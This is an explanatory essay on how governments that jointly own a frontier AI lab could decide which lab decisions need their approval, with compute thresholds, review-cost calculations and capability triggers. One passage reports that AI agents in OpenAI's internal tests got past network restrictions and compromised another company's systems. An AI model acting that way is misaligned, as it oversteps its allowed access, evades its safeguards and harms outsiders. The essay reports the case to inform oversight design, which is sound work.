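# Which decisions of a multinational frontier AI lab should require government approval

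## What a multinational AI lab is and how governments can control it

A multinational frontier AI lab is an organisation that several governments jointly own or fund to build artificial intelligence models near the limit of what anyone can currently make. Governments usually share a lab because of the cost. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, so it soon exceeds what most countries will spend alone.

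Two groups run such a lab. Management is the director and senior staff, who handle it day to day. The Council is the body in which the member governments vote, whatever its name in a given treaty or statute, and is not the Council of the European Union. The lab needs written rules for which group makes which decisions. A reserved decision is one the lab may not carry out until its member governments approve it. A delegated decision is one Management may take alone, within limits the governments have set.

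A trigger is the written condition that turns an ordinary decision into one that Management must submit or report. "The Council approves major training runs" is too vague to use as a trigger, because nobody can tell from it whether a particular run counts as major. Published proposals for joint labs list major decisions, and many of the items are about as vague. Making them more precise takes some knowledge of how a lab produces a model.

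### From plan to release

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A lab's work is to find good weights, check what they do and decide who may use them.

Work starts with planning. Staff choose a design, collect data, book computing time and try out ideas on small models, where a mistake wastes little money. Most of these experiments produce nothing useful.

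The next step is training. A language model's weights start as random values. The computer takes a stretch of text, predicts the next fragment (a "token"), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on thousands of chips. Staff then train the model further on examples of good answers, or reward it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). A training run is any computation that sets or changes a model's weights, so the term also covers this later work and small experiments. A clause that reserved "training runs" without a size threshold would send all of them to the Council.

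The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the most common model designs, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, that triggers a requirement.

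Next, staff test the model. They measure whether it can find security flaws in software, help a novice make a pathogen, or carry out long research tasks unattended. A capability threshold is a trigger based on what a model can do, as measured by these tests. Labs usually collect such thresholds in a safety framework, a written policy that sets out the safeguards each one requires. Management can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, but test results aren't available until there is a model to test.

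Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the lab, such as writing code, analysing experiments or preparing data for the next model. It happens before or without any release, and often begins before testing ends. External deployment lets people outside the lab use the model through an app or a connection to their own software, while the lab keeps the weights. In both cases the lab can still add a filter or switch the model off, but it loses that power over any copy of the weights that it hands out or publishes.

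Models also keep changing after release, as staff retrain them, connect them to new tools, and loosen filters that customers dislike. A material change is an alteration to an approved model or activity that is large enough to need fresh approval. The rules have to specify how large that is, or the lab and the government will each interpret it differently.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The nearest real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched on 2 December 2026 at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's press release, describes it as an open, non-profit research lab. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. The first phase has more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker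 AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. (A GPU is the type of chip on which labs train models.) Operations should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The public allotment of 100 million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable figure for a recent data-centre chip, the year's total would be roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A single run would have to use the whole public allotment for about eight months to cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips would shorten that by a factor of two or three, and the private partners may bring more computing power. Still, a compute threshold copied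 from rules for the biggest companies might apply to almost nothing that this lab does.

Approval triggers written for chatbots could fit EFAI's research badly, because its founders want to go beyond large language models. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* on what looks like the same project under an earlier name, the European Frontier AI initiative. Its early priorities included AI agents, reinforcement learning, robotics-style "physical AI" and world models, which simulate an environment.

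The founders have chosen a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) as the lab's legal form, and the Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals. The European Union created this form in Decision 2022/2481, which also sets its digital targets for 2030. At least three member states must take part, and they send the Commission draft statutes and a description of the project. If the Commission accepts the application, the consortium becomes a legal person that can sign contracts and own property, including intellectual property.

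Only governments that contribute money or something else of value get a vote. Companies, international organisations and some non-EU countries may become members if the statutes allow it, but the member states must jointly hold a majority of the votes. If EFAI's private partners joined the consortium, their €800 million would not give them control of it.

An EDIC needs at least two bodies, an assembly of members and a director. The assembly, which would be the Council in the sense used above, has "full decision-making powers", including adoption of the budget. It appoints the director, who is the executive body and legal representative. The Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions without a vote. If a centrally managed EU programme contributes funding, the Commission gains a veto, but only over decisions "related only to actions financed under" such programmes. It probably could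 not veto a training run that mixed EU-financed and nationally financed computing time, though the wording is open to dispute.

The assembly of an EDIC must make its decisions public within 15 days. This is harmless for a budget but awkward for an approval to study how a model finds flaws in power-station software. CFG expected the lab to take on this kind of security-sensitive work, which is best done in-house. Moving a decision from the director to the assembly would therefore make it public, unless the statutes provide a lawful way to publish the fact of a decision without its details.

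The Decision requires the statutes to contain "specific governance provisions", voting rights, and rules on who owns infrastructure, intellectual property and other assets (presumably including weights), but it leaves their content to the founders, including how to divide powers between the assembly and the director. As of early December 2026, the founders have published no statutes for EFAI and no account of who decides what. No public text shows whether the EDIC will be the lab itself or only the vehicle through which governments hold their share of it. In the second arrangement, the assembly would control the consortium, and its power over the lab would depend on further documents. There is also a committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) notes, but its role is advisory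 and does not settle who decides.

All seven EFAI countries are already in a consortium of this type, the Digital Commons EDIC, which supports open-source software. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Luxembourg set it up in October 2025, and Poland and Finland are observers. Its assembly unanimously approved a director, who was due to start on 1 April 2026, about half a year after the founding, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). If EFAI is to open by the middle of 2027, its founders will have to write the division of powers within months.

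### Forms of control

Governments that fund a lab have some power over it even without a list of decisions that need their approval. They set the budget, pick the director and, in EFAI's case, supply the computers. These powers are imprecise. Cutting off computing time to stop one experiment, for example, stops all the others too. Control over particular decisions comes in five common forms, which differ mainly in what happens when the governments say nothing. Decision 2022/2481 contains versions of most of them, chiefly for the Commission's supervision of an EDIC, and shows how legislators word them.

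Under prior approval, a decision cannot take effect without explicit consent. If management wants to publish the weights of its strongest model, for example, it must wait until the Council votes yes. Prior approval suits acts that cannot be undone. An EDIC needs it to change its seat, its liability rules or its winding-up procedure, and the Commission must approve the amendment through the same procedure it used to set up the consortium.

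A veto period lets management act unless the Council objects by a deadline. For example, management announces that it will offer a tested model to hospitals in the member countries, waits 30 days, and goes ahead if the Council has not objected. This works like deemed approval, which takes effect automatically when the reviewer has not answered by the deadline. An EDIC has 10 days after adopting a less essential change to its statutes to submit the text to the Commission, which then has 60 days to object, with reasons. The change takes effect when the 60 days run out, or sooner if the Commission waives the wait. The waiver is worth copying because it lets urgent decisions take effect sooner without shortening the period for everyone.

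Notification means that management tells the Council of a decision, before or after acting on it, but doesn't need the Council's consent. For example, management might let its engineers start using a new model to write code and inform the Council within a week. Similarly, in EDIC law, a member state that contributes nothing can become an observer just by notifying the consortium. A notice has little force unless someone on the Council's side reads it and has the power to pause the activity.

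Under a standing policy, the Council gives its approval in advance. For example, it adopts the lab's safety framework once, and Management may then release any model below the framework's capability thresholds without another vote. The Council can also adopt a de minimis exemption for activities below a stated size or risk, which then require neither approval nor notification. It could cover, for instance, any training run that uses less than a thousandth of the lab's yearly computing time. Most of a lab's work will have to proceed under policies like these because there is so much of it. But if Management can rewrite a policy such as the safety framework alone, the Council's approval of it does not limit what Management can do.

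In an audit, outside inspectors come once a year to compare the logs of who copied model weights with the list of people allowed to copy them. They can discover that a copy has left the building but cannot retrieve it, and staff who expect an inspection tend to keep better records. EDICs must publish an annual activity report and a financial report, which their assembly approves. A lab's report on itself is a weaker check than an outside inspection, and the difference could be serious for model weights.

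### Lists that are too long or too short

Requiring prior government approval for every decision would slow the lab down and make the approvals less effective. Suppose seven governments must decide unanimously, and each has a 90% chance of having consulted its ministries and satisfied its experts by the time a file comes up. All seven will be ready to vote only 0.9^7, or 48%, of the time. More than half of the files will slip to the next meeting, while commercial labs settle the same questions in an afternoon. For this sort of reason, CFG urged EFAI's planners to move away from consensus. It also urged them to mix technical and political people on the board. Majority voting reduces the delay but not the number of files. Officials who receive two hundred technical files a year will stop reading them, and their approvals will then protect nobody. Management will also learn to split projects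 into pieces that fall just below the threshold for approval.

A short list of decisions that need government approval is more comfortable for governments until something goes wrong. Suppose the director, acting within delegated powers, gives a foreign research partner access to a model, and six months later someone at the partner uses it to break into a ministry in one of the member countries. By default, the members of an EDIC are liable for its debts only up to their contributions, which caps each government's financial loss but not the political damage. A minister who has to explain the affair in parliament will have voted on a budget and a director, but will have first heard of the partner that week. Pleading a lack of authority will not help much, because the assembly had full decision-making powers and could have reserved the decision for itself.

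## Choosing what goes on the list

Few people have tried to list the decisions governments should reserve when they share an AI lab. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on arms exports. They left the question of a future AI institution's key decisions for later work. Two proposals for joint labs have since included such lists.

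### The published lists

The more explicit list is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a joint lab to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The lab's working name is "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. The United States and eight allies would found it and hire one or more companies to do the development. An appendix drafts the treaty in plain English and names nine major decisions:

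- which company develops the AI
- constraints on the model's values, for example that it must not be loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a country or company that wants to join and accepts the rules
- whether a non-member is "in good standing", and so may share profits and trade in AI
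- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the organisation's agreements

Forethought's list of major decisions has nine items, but elsewhere the draft requires the same two-thirds of votes for a tenth, the lab's scaling policy, which is a type of safety framework.

Everything else needs a simple majority, and votes follow equity. The United States would hold 52%, so it could take any unlisted decision alone. Apart from physical safeguards such as kill switches in the data centres, the list is the other members' main protection, but it may not hold if companies invest. The other eight founders would together hold 15% of the equity, countries in good standing would get 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies that invest get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or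 67.5%, enough to pass every item on the list without an ally. The main text of the proposal closes this gap by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

The other list is in the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint for a mainly European lab modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN. A board of political representatives from the member countries would appoint and replace the executive director and set the terms of membership. It would also approve the safety framework, "significant scaling and dissemination decisions", a plan for changing the lab's governance as AI advances, and any new layer of management. The director would manage daily work and report every quarter.

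The blueprint doesn't define "significant", and its procedure has a gap. A separate board of independent experts would propose the scaling and dissemination decisions that the politicians vote on. If those experts and the director both consider a model unremarkable, the politicians may never get to vote on it.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would instead give a monopoly to one consortium, whose member states would ban everyone else from training models above a compute threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, calls this an "exclusive mandate" for critical frontier research. The mandate specifies who may build advanced AI but not which steps inside the consortium need its members' consent. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to stop building if it cannot prove its models safe, but they don't say who would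 judge the proof. Miotti would have world leaders and the consortium's researchers weigh the evidence together, but he doesn't provide a voting rule or a list of decisions that need consent either. The monopoly makes this omission worse because there would be no other frontier lab to compare the consortium with.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent list, from outside the debate about joint labs. It proposes an independent supervisor inside each private frontier lab, with the power to stop three acts: a training run that would use more computation than a set limit, the release of a model whose abilities exceed a set level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). These triggers are more precise than those in the two joint-lab lists, though the paper does not give numbers for the thresholds.

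| Does the decision need outside or government approval? | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | Supervisor in a private lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the developer or director | Yes | Yes | No |
| The lab's own large training runs | No | If "significant" | Above a stated size |
| Using models inside the lab | No | No | Only agents outside a sandbox |
| Automating AI research | No | No | No |
| Deployment to outsiders | Yes | If "significant" | Above a stated capability |
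| Releasing weights | Yes | If "significant" | Above a stated capability |
| Constraints on the model's values | Yes | No | No |
| Safety framework | Yes, in a separate clause | Yes | No |
| Membership | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither joint-lab list mentions internal deployment or automated research. A lawyer could argue that Forethought's item on deployment covers use inside the lab, but nothing else in the draft supports that reading. The omission of automated research is odder. The same draft treaty requires a member that trains its own model above 10^27 FLOP to accept oversight to verify that the model cannot do much AI research. Inside the joint lab, the United States could decide alone to give a model that ability, because this would be an ordinary decision. Yet Forethought wants a joint lab partly so that its owners can slow down when AI starts to speed up its own development.

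Internal use of AI can harm outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This happened without any release to customers, so a list that begins with deployment would not have covered it.

### Five questions for each candidate

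A drafter can put the same five questions to every candidate for the list.

1. Can the lab undo it? People control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. If the lab can reverse an act within a day, the Council can usually wait for a report.
2. Does it put people outside the lab at risk? Staff chose to work near an experimental system. A hospital whose computers the system attacks did not, and its government will have to answer for the damage.
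3. Does it shift power between members? Management works for all the owners and has no mandate to settle disputes between them, such as which country gets a new model first.
4. Is it rare enough to review? Ministers and their advisers can study perhaps a dozen serious files a year.
5. Can someone check the trigger before the act? Approval has to come first, so the trigger must rest on something people know by then, such as the planned size of a training run. "Any model that turns out to be dangerous" fails.

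The strongest candidates for government approval are decisions that are both irreversible and risky to outsiders, or that shift power between members. Irreversibility alone isn't enough, because deleting the data from a failed experiment is permanent but doesn't need government approval. Risk to outsiders isn't enough either if the lab can quickly switch off the source. If one of these candidates comes up too often for case-by-case review, a standing policy should cover it. If nobody can check in time whether the event that triggers approval has occurred, the drafter should look for an earlier and more visible act to use as the trigger.

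Publishing the weights of the lab's strongest model clearly belongs on the list. The lab can't recall the copies, strangers can misuse them, and every member loses control of something it paid for. Requiring approval is also practical, because a release might happen only once or twice a year, and someone has to upload a file, which gives governments a specific step to approve.

Some items on the published lists are less suited to a government vote. Forethought's item on good standing affects power and money, but there are nearly two hundred countries, and voting regularly on each would take up too much of the Council's time. It would be better for the Council to vote only on changes to a country's status. "Enforcement" covers everything from sending a warning letter to cutting a country out of the AI trade, and only cutting a country out needs a vote of governments. Adding management layers,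 an item on the Centre for Future Generations' list, is easy to reverse and endangers nobody. The item is meant to protect researchers from bureaucracy, and a fixed limit on layers in the statutes would do that without a vote.

Automated research could change the balance between members and speed up everything else the lab does, but it is hard to put to a vote because it arrives gradually. Staff let a model suggest experiments, then write the code, then run the code overnight, and no single step obviously calls for a Council vote. This may be why automated research is missing from the lists. A usable trigger would have to be a visible step, such as allowing agents to start large training runs without a person's signature.

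By the same test, the director should be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model without asking anyone, because stopping too late may do much more harm than the delay from an unnecessary stop. Miotti wants regular drills to measure how long a shutdown takes, and a vote among governments would add days to that time. Restarting is a better candidate for government approval.

### What a review costs

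Even a decision that passes all five questions may not be worth a long review. A rough calculation shows what matters. For each decision that goes to the Council,

net value = p × s × H − D − (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance that the decision would cause serious harm, s is the chance that the review catches it, and H is the size of the harm. D is the loss from waiting for the review, f is the chance that the Council blocks a harmless decision, and F is the loss from that block.

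The Centre for Future Generations put the cost of its lab at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years. The midpoint works out to about €208 million a week. The other inputs are assumptions. Suppose a review takes four weeks and holds up a tenth of the lab's work, so that D is €83 million. Suppose the Council wrongly blocks one harmless decision in ten, and each block holds up the same tenth of the lab's work for another 13 weeks, so that F is €271 million. Suppose also that one submitted decision in a hundred is seriously harmful and would cause €10 billion in damage, and that the review catches half of these decisions.

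The review then prevents an expected €50 million of harm but costs €110 million, so it isn't worth doing. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harm prevented (€ million) | Cost (€ million) | Net value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 110 | −60 |
| Review catches every harmful decision | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| No false alarms | 50 | 83 | −33 |
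| Review takes one week | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| Review holds up 2% of the lab | 50 | 22 | +28 |
| 5% of submitted decisions are harmful | 250 | 109 | +141 |
| Harm is €100 billion | 500 | 110 | +390 |

Whether this review is worthwhile depends most on the size and likelihood of the harm, then on how much of the lab has to wait and for how long. Neither perfect reviewers nor an end to false alarms would be enough to make it worthwhile. The wording of the trigger directly affects the likelihood of harm in the cases reviewed. If it exempts harmless decisions but still catches the same dangerous ones, a larger share of the submitted decisions will be harmful, and the Council will have fewer files to read.

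The calculation also shows why reversibility matters. A flaw might let criminals do €100 million of damage a day. If customers reach the model through the lab's own servers, and staff switch it off after five days, the damage is €500 million. If the lab has published the weights, and everyone else takes 100 days to repair their defences, the damage is €10 billion. If only 2% of the lab waits for the review in both cases, because most researchers can carry on, reviewing the release of the weights gains €28 million and reviewing server access loses about €19 million.

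The number of reviews also matters, because on the original assumptions a hundred a year would use up the equivalent of 53 weeks of the entire lab's work.

These figures are for a very expensive lab. EFAI has announced about a thirtieth of the resources, counting its private money and valuing its public GPU hours at €2 each, so waiting costs it proportionally less. With the original one-in-a-hundred chance of harm, a four-week review is worth its cost if the possible damage exceeds about €730 million, compared with €22 billion for the larger lab. EFAI can therefore afford more caution per decision, although its models may also be less dangerous.

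Spending is an imperfect measure of how much a delay harms the lab. A lab in a close race could lose more by waiting a week than it spends in that week, and Forethought lists falling behind competitors as one of the main dangers of a bureaucratic international project. Money is an even worse measure of some harms, such as a government using the lab's model to seize power at home.

### How long the list should be

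Forethought argues for a short list because a long one could prevent the lab from being created. The United States could build AGI alone, so it will share control only if the terms restrict it lightly. Letting it decide most questions by simple majority makes the offer acceptable and keeps decisions quick, while the allies retain some influence through the major decisions. Each item added to the list gives the allies another way to block the United States, the largest investor.

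The original Intelsat only partly supports this argument. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, under which the United States began with about 60% of the votes. Fourteen important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously, and the satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The list, which was longer than Forethought's list for AGI and included the budget, evidently did not keep the United States out or prevent fast work.

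The feasibility argument also depends on one dominant member that might walk away. EFAI has no such member among its seven countries, so its founders have less reason to keep the list short for any one of them.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model without a joint Council. One or more companies develop AGI, and investors worldwide, including foreign governments, can buy their shares. Governments set general rules for responsible development. The host government can also block a particular line of development or keep a product off the market. Other governments can vote their shares and regulate what the companies sell in their own countries. Bostrom argues that company law and property rights already exist and have survived many disputes, whereas a new international body would take a long time to set up and might be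 too slow to compete.

Bostrom himself expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very quickly. Effective oversight may then require government staff inside the company or a board that watches it continuously, which is much closer to a joint lab than his basic model is. Under his basic model, if several governments already owned a lab together, only the member hosting it would have the power to block its decisions. The others would have money in the lab but no comparable veto, and a reserved list is supposed to prevent that sort of imbalance. His general rules are still a good way to handle decisions that come up every week.

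The first argument for a longer list is about the burden of proof. Miotti objects that under company safety policies, development continues until an auditor finds something dangerous. He would make developers show that a system is safe before each critical experiment, as nuclear plant operators must. He applies the rule to companies, but the same reasoning applies to a lab that governments own, and it would put large training runs and risky experiments on the list as well as releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a release is only the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By the time it needs approval, staff have already chosen the training environments and the tests, and decided which incidents were minor.

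Rosenbacke and colleagues are right about how a release comes about, but a Council can't vote on hundreds of earlier choices, and they don't ask it to. They want a written record with a named person for each consequential decision, and they limit the power to stop to their three acts. Requiring approval would also have missed a crucial moment in the OpenAI case. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, so in May they would not have known they had anything to submit. Better monitoring might have helped. Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe, so a Council that applied his standard strictly would have to refuse every large training run.

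The argument for requiring approval of more decisions is strongest for internal deployment and automated research, because both can do serious damage before any release and the drafter can define narrowly when approval is required. The argument is much weaker for the everyday decisions made while developing a model.

The list needs a rule for changing it. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, every decision requires consensus, and Russia has used this to obstruct updates to the control lists, as Wasil and colleagues report. If a joint lab needed unanimity to revise a compute threshold, one member could block the revision in the same way. Forethought's draft has the opposite problem. It lets the organisation vary its compute threshold over time but doesn't include this among the major decisions, so the United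 States could raise the threshold by itself. A safer rule would let a qualified majority of members adjust the numbers, but require a treaty amendment to remove an item.

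## Approving training runs

Management knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so training runs are among the easier decisions to put to a vote. A newly trained model does no harm until someone steals its weights or uses it. Requiring approval beforehand lets governments ask whether the lab can protect and control the model it plans to train.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recently delayed a training run for this kind of reason. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next frontier model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). No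 particular incident prompted the delay. A four-week review by a Council would have been shorter than this delay.

### How to measure a run

The size of a training run is usually estimated as six operations per weight per token. Predicting a token takes two of these, because the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

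Training a model with 200 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation uses active weights because many large models send each token through only part of the network. A model with a trillion weights might use 200 billion for each token, so a clause based on the full trillion would overstate the run's compute fivefold.

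An auditor can check the figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes 52 days. Chip logs showing 80 days of work point to restarts, an abandoned attempt or unreported training. On EFAI's public computers, the same run would use the whole allotment for about 47 days.

### Thresholds in current rules

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, both use compute thresholds. So does Forethought's draft treaty.

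| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model for serious risks, reduces them, secures the model and reports serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes a report on the model at release and reports serious safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| Forethought's draft treaty | 10^27 | A member that trains its own model outside the joint lab needs the lab's approval and accepts oversight |

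The 1.8 × 10^25 run crosses only the European threshold. Neither law requires a lab to get permission to train. A threshold that triggers paperwork can be fairly low, since a harmless model that crosses it wastes only some staff time. If crossing the same threshold triggered a vote of seven governments, each harmless model above it could delay the lab for weeks.

If each training run at or above a threshold needs a vote, the maximum number of votes a year is the lab's annual computing budget divided by the threshold, rounded down. EFAI's public allotment is about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP allows up to 14 votes, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 allows four, and a threshold of 10^26 allows one. Computing power from private partners would raise these limits.

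### Why a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group, researchers make such estimates by placing many models on one capability scale, adding data on the computation used to train each, and statistically separating the effects of extra computation from those of better software.

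If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A treaty that took two years to ratify could therefore have an outdated threshold by the time it took effect.

In March 2025, the software blogger Willison (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but future models would be much bigger. Yet Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, still used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had generally guessed that they used more, so any efficiency estimates based on those guesses may be too low.

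Dividing the threshold by six every year is the obvious fix, but after two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP could trigger up to 50 votes a year at EFAI instead of one. Whether the extra votes are worthwhile depends on what the governments fear. If they fear surprises at the frontier, the threshold can stay where it is, because an ability that many companies already have is no surprise. If they fear that a model will help someone make a pathogen, training FLOP is a poor guide to the danger, because a small model with that ability is as dangerous as a large one.

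### What to count

Pretraining used to account for nearly all the computation that went into a model, but it no longer does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the computer then adjusts the weights. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, because the weights don't change during writing. The lab may also use a different model to write synthetic training text.

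The table follows the 200-billion-weight model through a plausible history. The token counts after pretraining are assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Another model with 500 billion active weights writes 5 trillion tokens of training text | 2 × 5×10^11 × 5×10^12 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 2×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| The model writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 2×10^11 × 2×10^13 | 0.8 × 10^25 |
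| Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights on 5 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 2×10^11 × 5×10^12 | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Five later rounds of fine-tuning, 800 billion tokens each | 5 × 6 × 2×10^11 × 8×10^11 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 4.2 × 10^25 |

Suppose the threshold for review is 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations. A clause that counts only "computation that changes the model's weights" leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data. A model whose full total is above the threshold could then be counted at 2.9 × 10^25 and not be reviewed. The recitals of the EU AI Act avoid this by including synthetic data generation as well as pretraining and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total.

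Distillation, in which staff train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), is harder to deal with. Training a student with 20 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating those tokens with the 200-billion-weight model adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still less than a tenth of the threshold, although the student may be able to do much of what the teacher can. Counting the teacher's own training would put the student over the threshold, but it would also send every small copy to the Council. A better solution is for the student to inherit the conditions that governments attached to the teacher.

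Staff can also split a run. They could stop at 2.5 × 10^25, save the weights and continue next quarter under a new project name, or train several parts at different sites and merge them. An aggregation rule has to follow the model through all of this. One possible wording is:

1. A model's counted computation is every arithmetic operation, on whole or decimal numbers, that trained its weights or any earlier weights from which they derive, or that produced or graded its training data.
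2. Management must obtain the Council's approval before a model's counted computation exceeds 3 × 10^25 operations. Dividing the work between projects, sites, contractors or periods does not change the total.
3. Each approval states a maximum. Management may exceed it by up to one third in later training and needs fresh approval beyond that.
4. If the lab starts from another developer's weights, it adds the published computation behind them or, failing that, an independent auditor's estimate.
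5. A model that learns mainly from another model's outputs stays under the conditions of that model's approval.
6. Experiments do not count if neither their weights nor their outputs go into the model.

The one-third allowance keeps a small update to a large approved model from triggering a vote. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. Item 4 could matter to EFAI, which might save money by building on weights that another company has published.

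Item 6 is the weak point because staff could use 10^26 FLOP on experiments, learn how to train efficiently, and then produce a strong model in a final run that stays under the threshold. Counting every experiment towards every later model would be unworkable, so experiments need a separate limit, such as an annual ceiling on all the lab's computation.

### Triggers based on ability

Governments care about FLOP mostly as a rough indicator of what a model will be able to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules based directly on capabilities, including blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

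A capability trigger is workable for deployment but awkward for training. By the time a test shows that a model can break into a power station's computers, the lab already holds the model's weights. The Council can refuse further training, but it can no longer stop the lab from building a model with that ability. A trigger for training runs therefore has to rely on forecasts or on tests of a partly trained model.

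*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models are becoming too capable for the tests that developers used to show that a system fell short of a danger level. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is also no agreed unit of ability. A five-point rise near the top of a test may represent a far bigger change than the same rise near the bottom, so "a 10% increase in capability" would be useless as a trigger for approval.

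### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity can be measured during training and is a closer measure of ability than FLOP is. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a common metric on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

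During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(correct token)

where the sum runs over the n tokens of a test text that the model has not seen. A perfect predictor would score zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures: about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 and does not know what they will be. Labs would commit not to pass a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

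In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the old pace, loss would take roughly three years to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window. At the new pace, it would take about five months, less than the time between two annual meetings.

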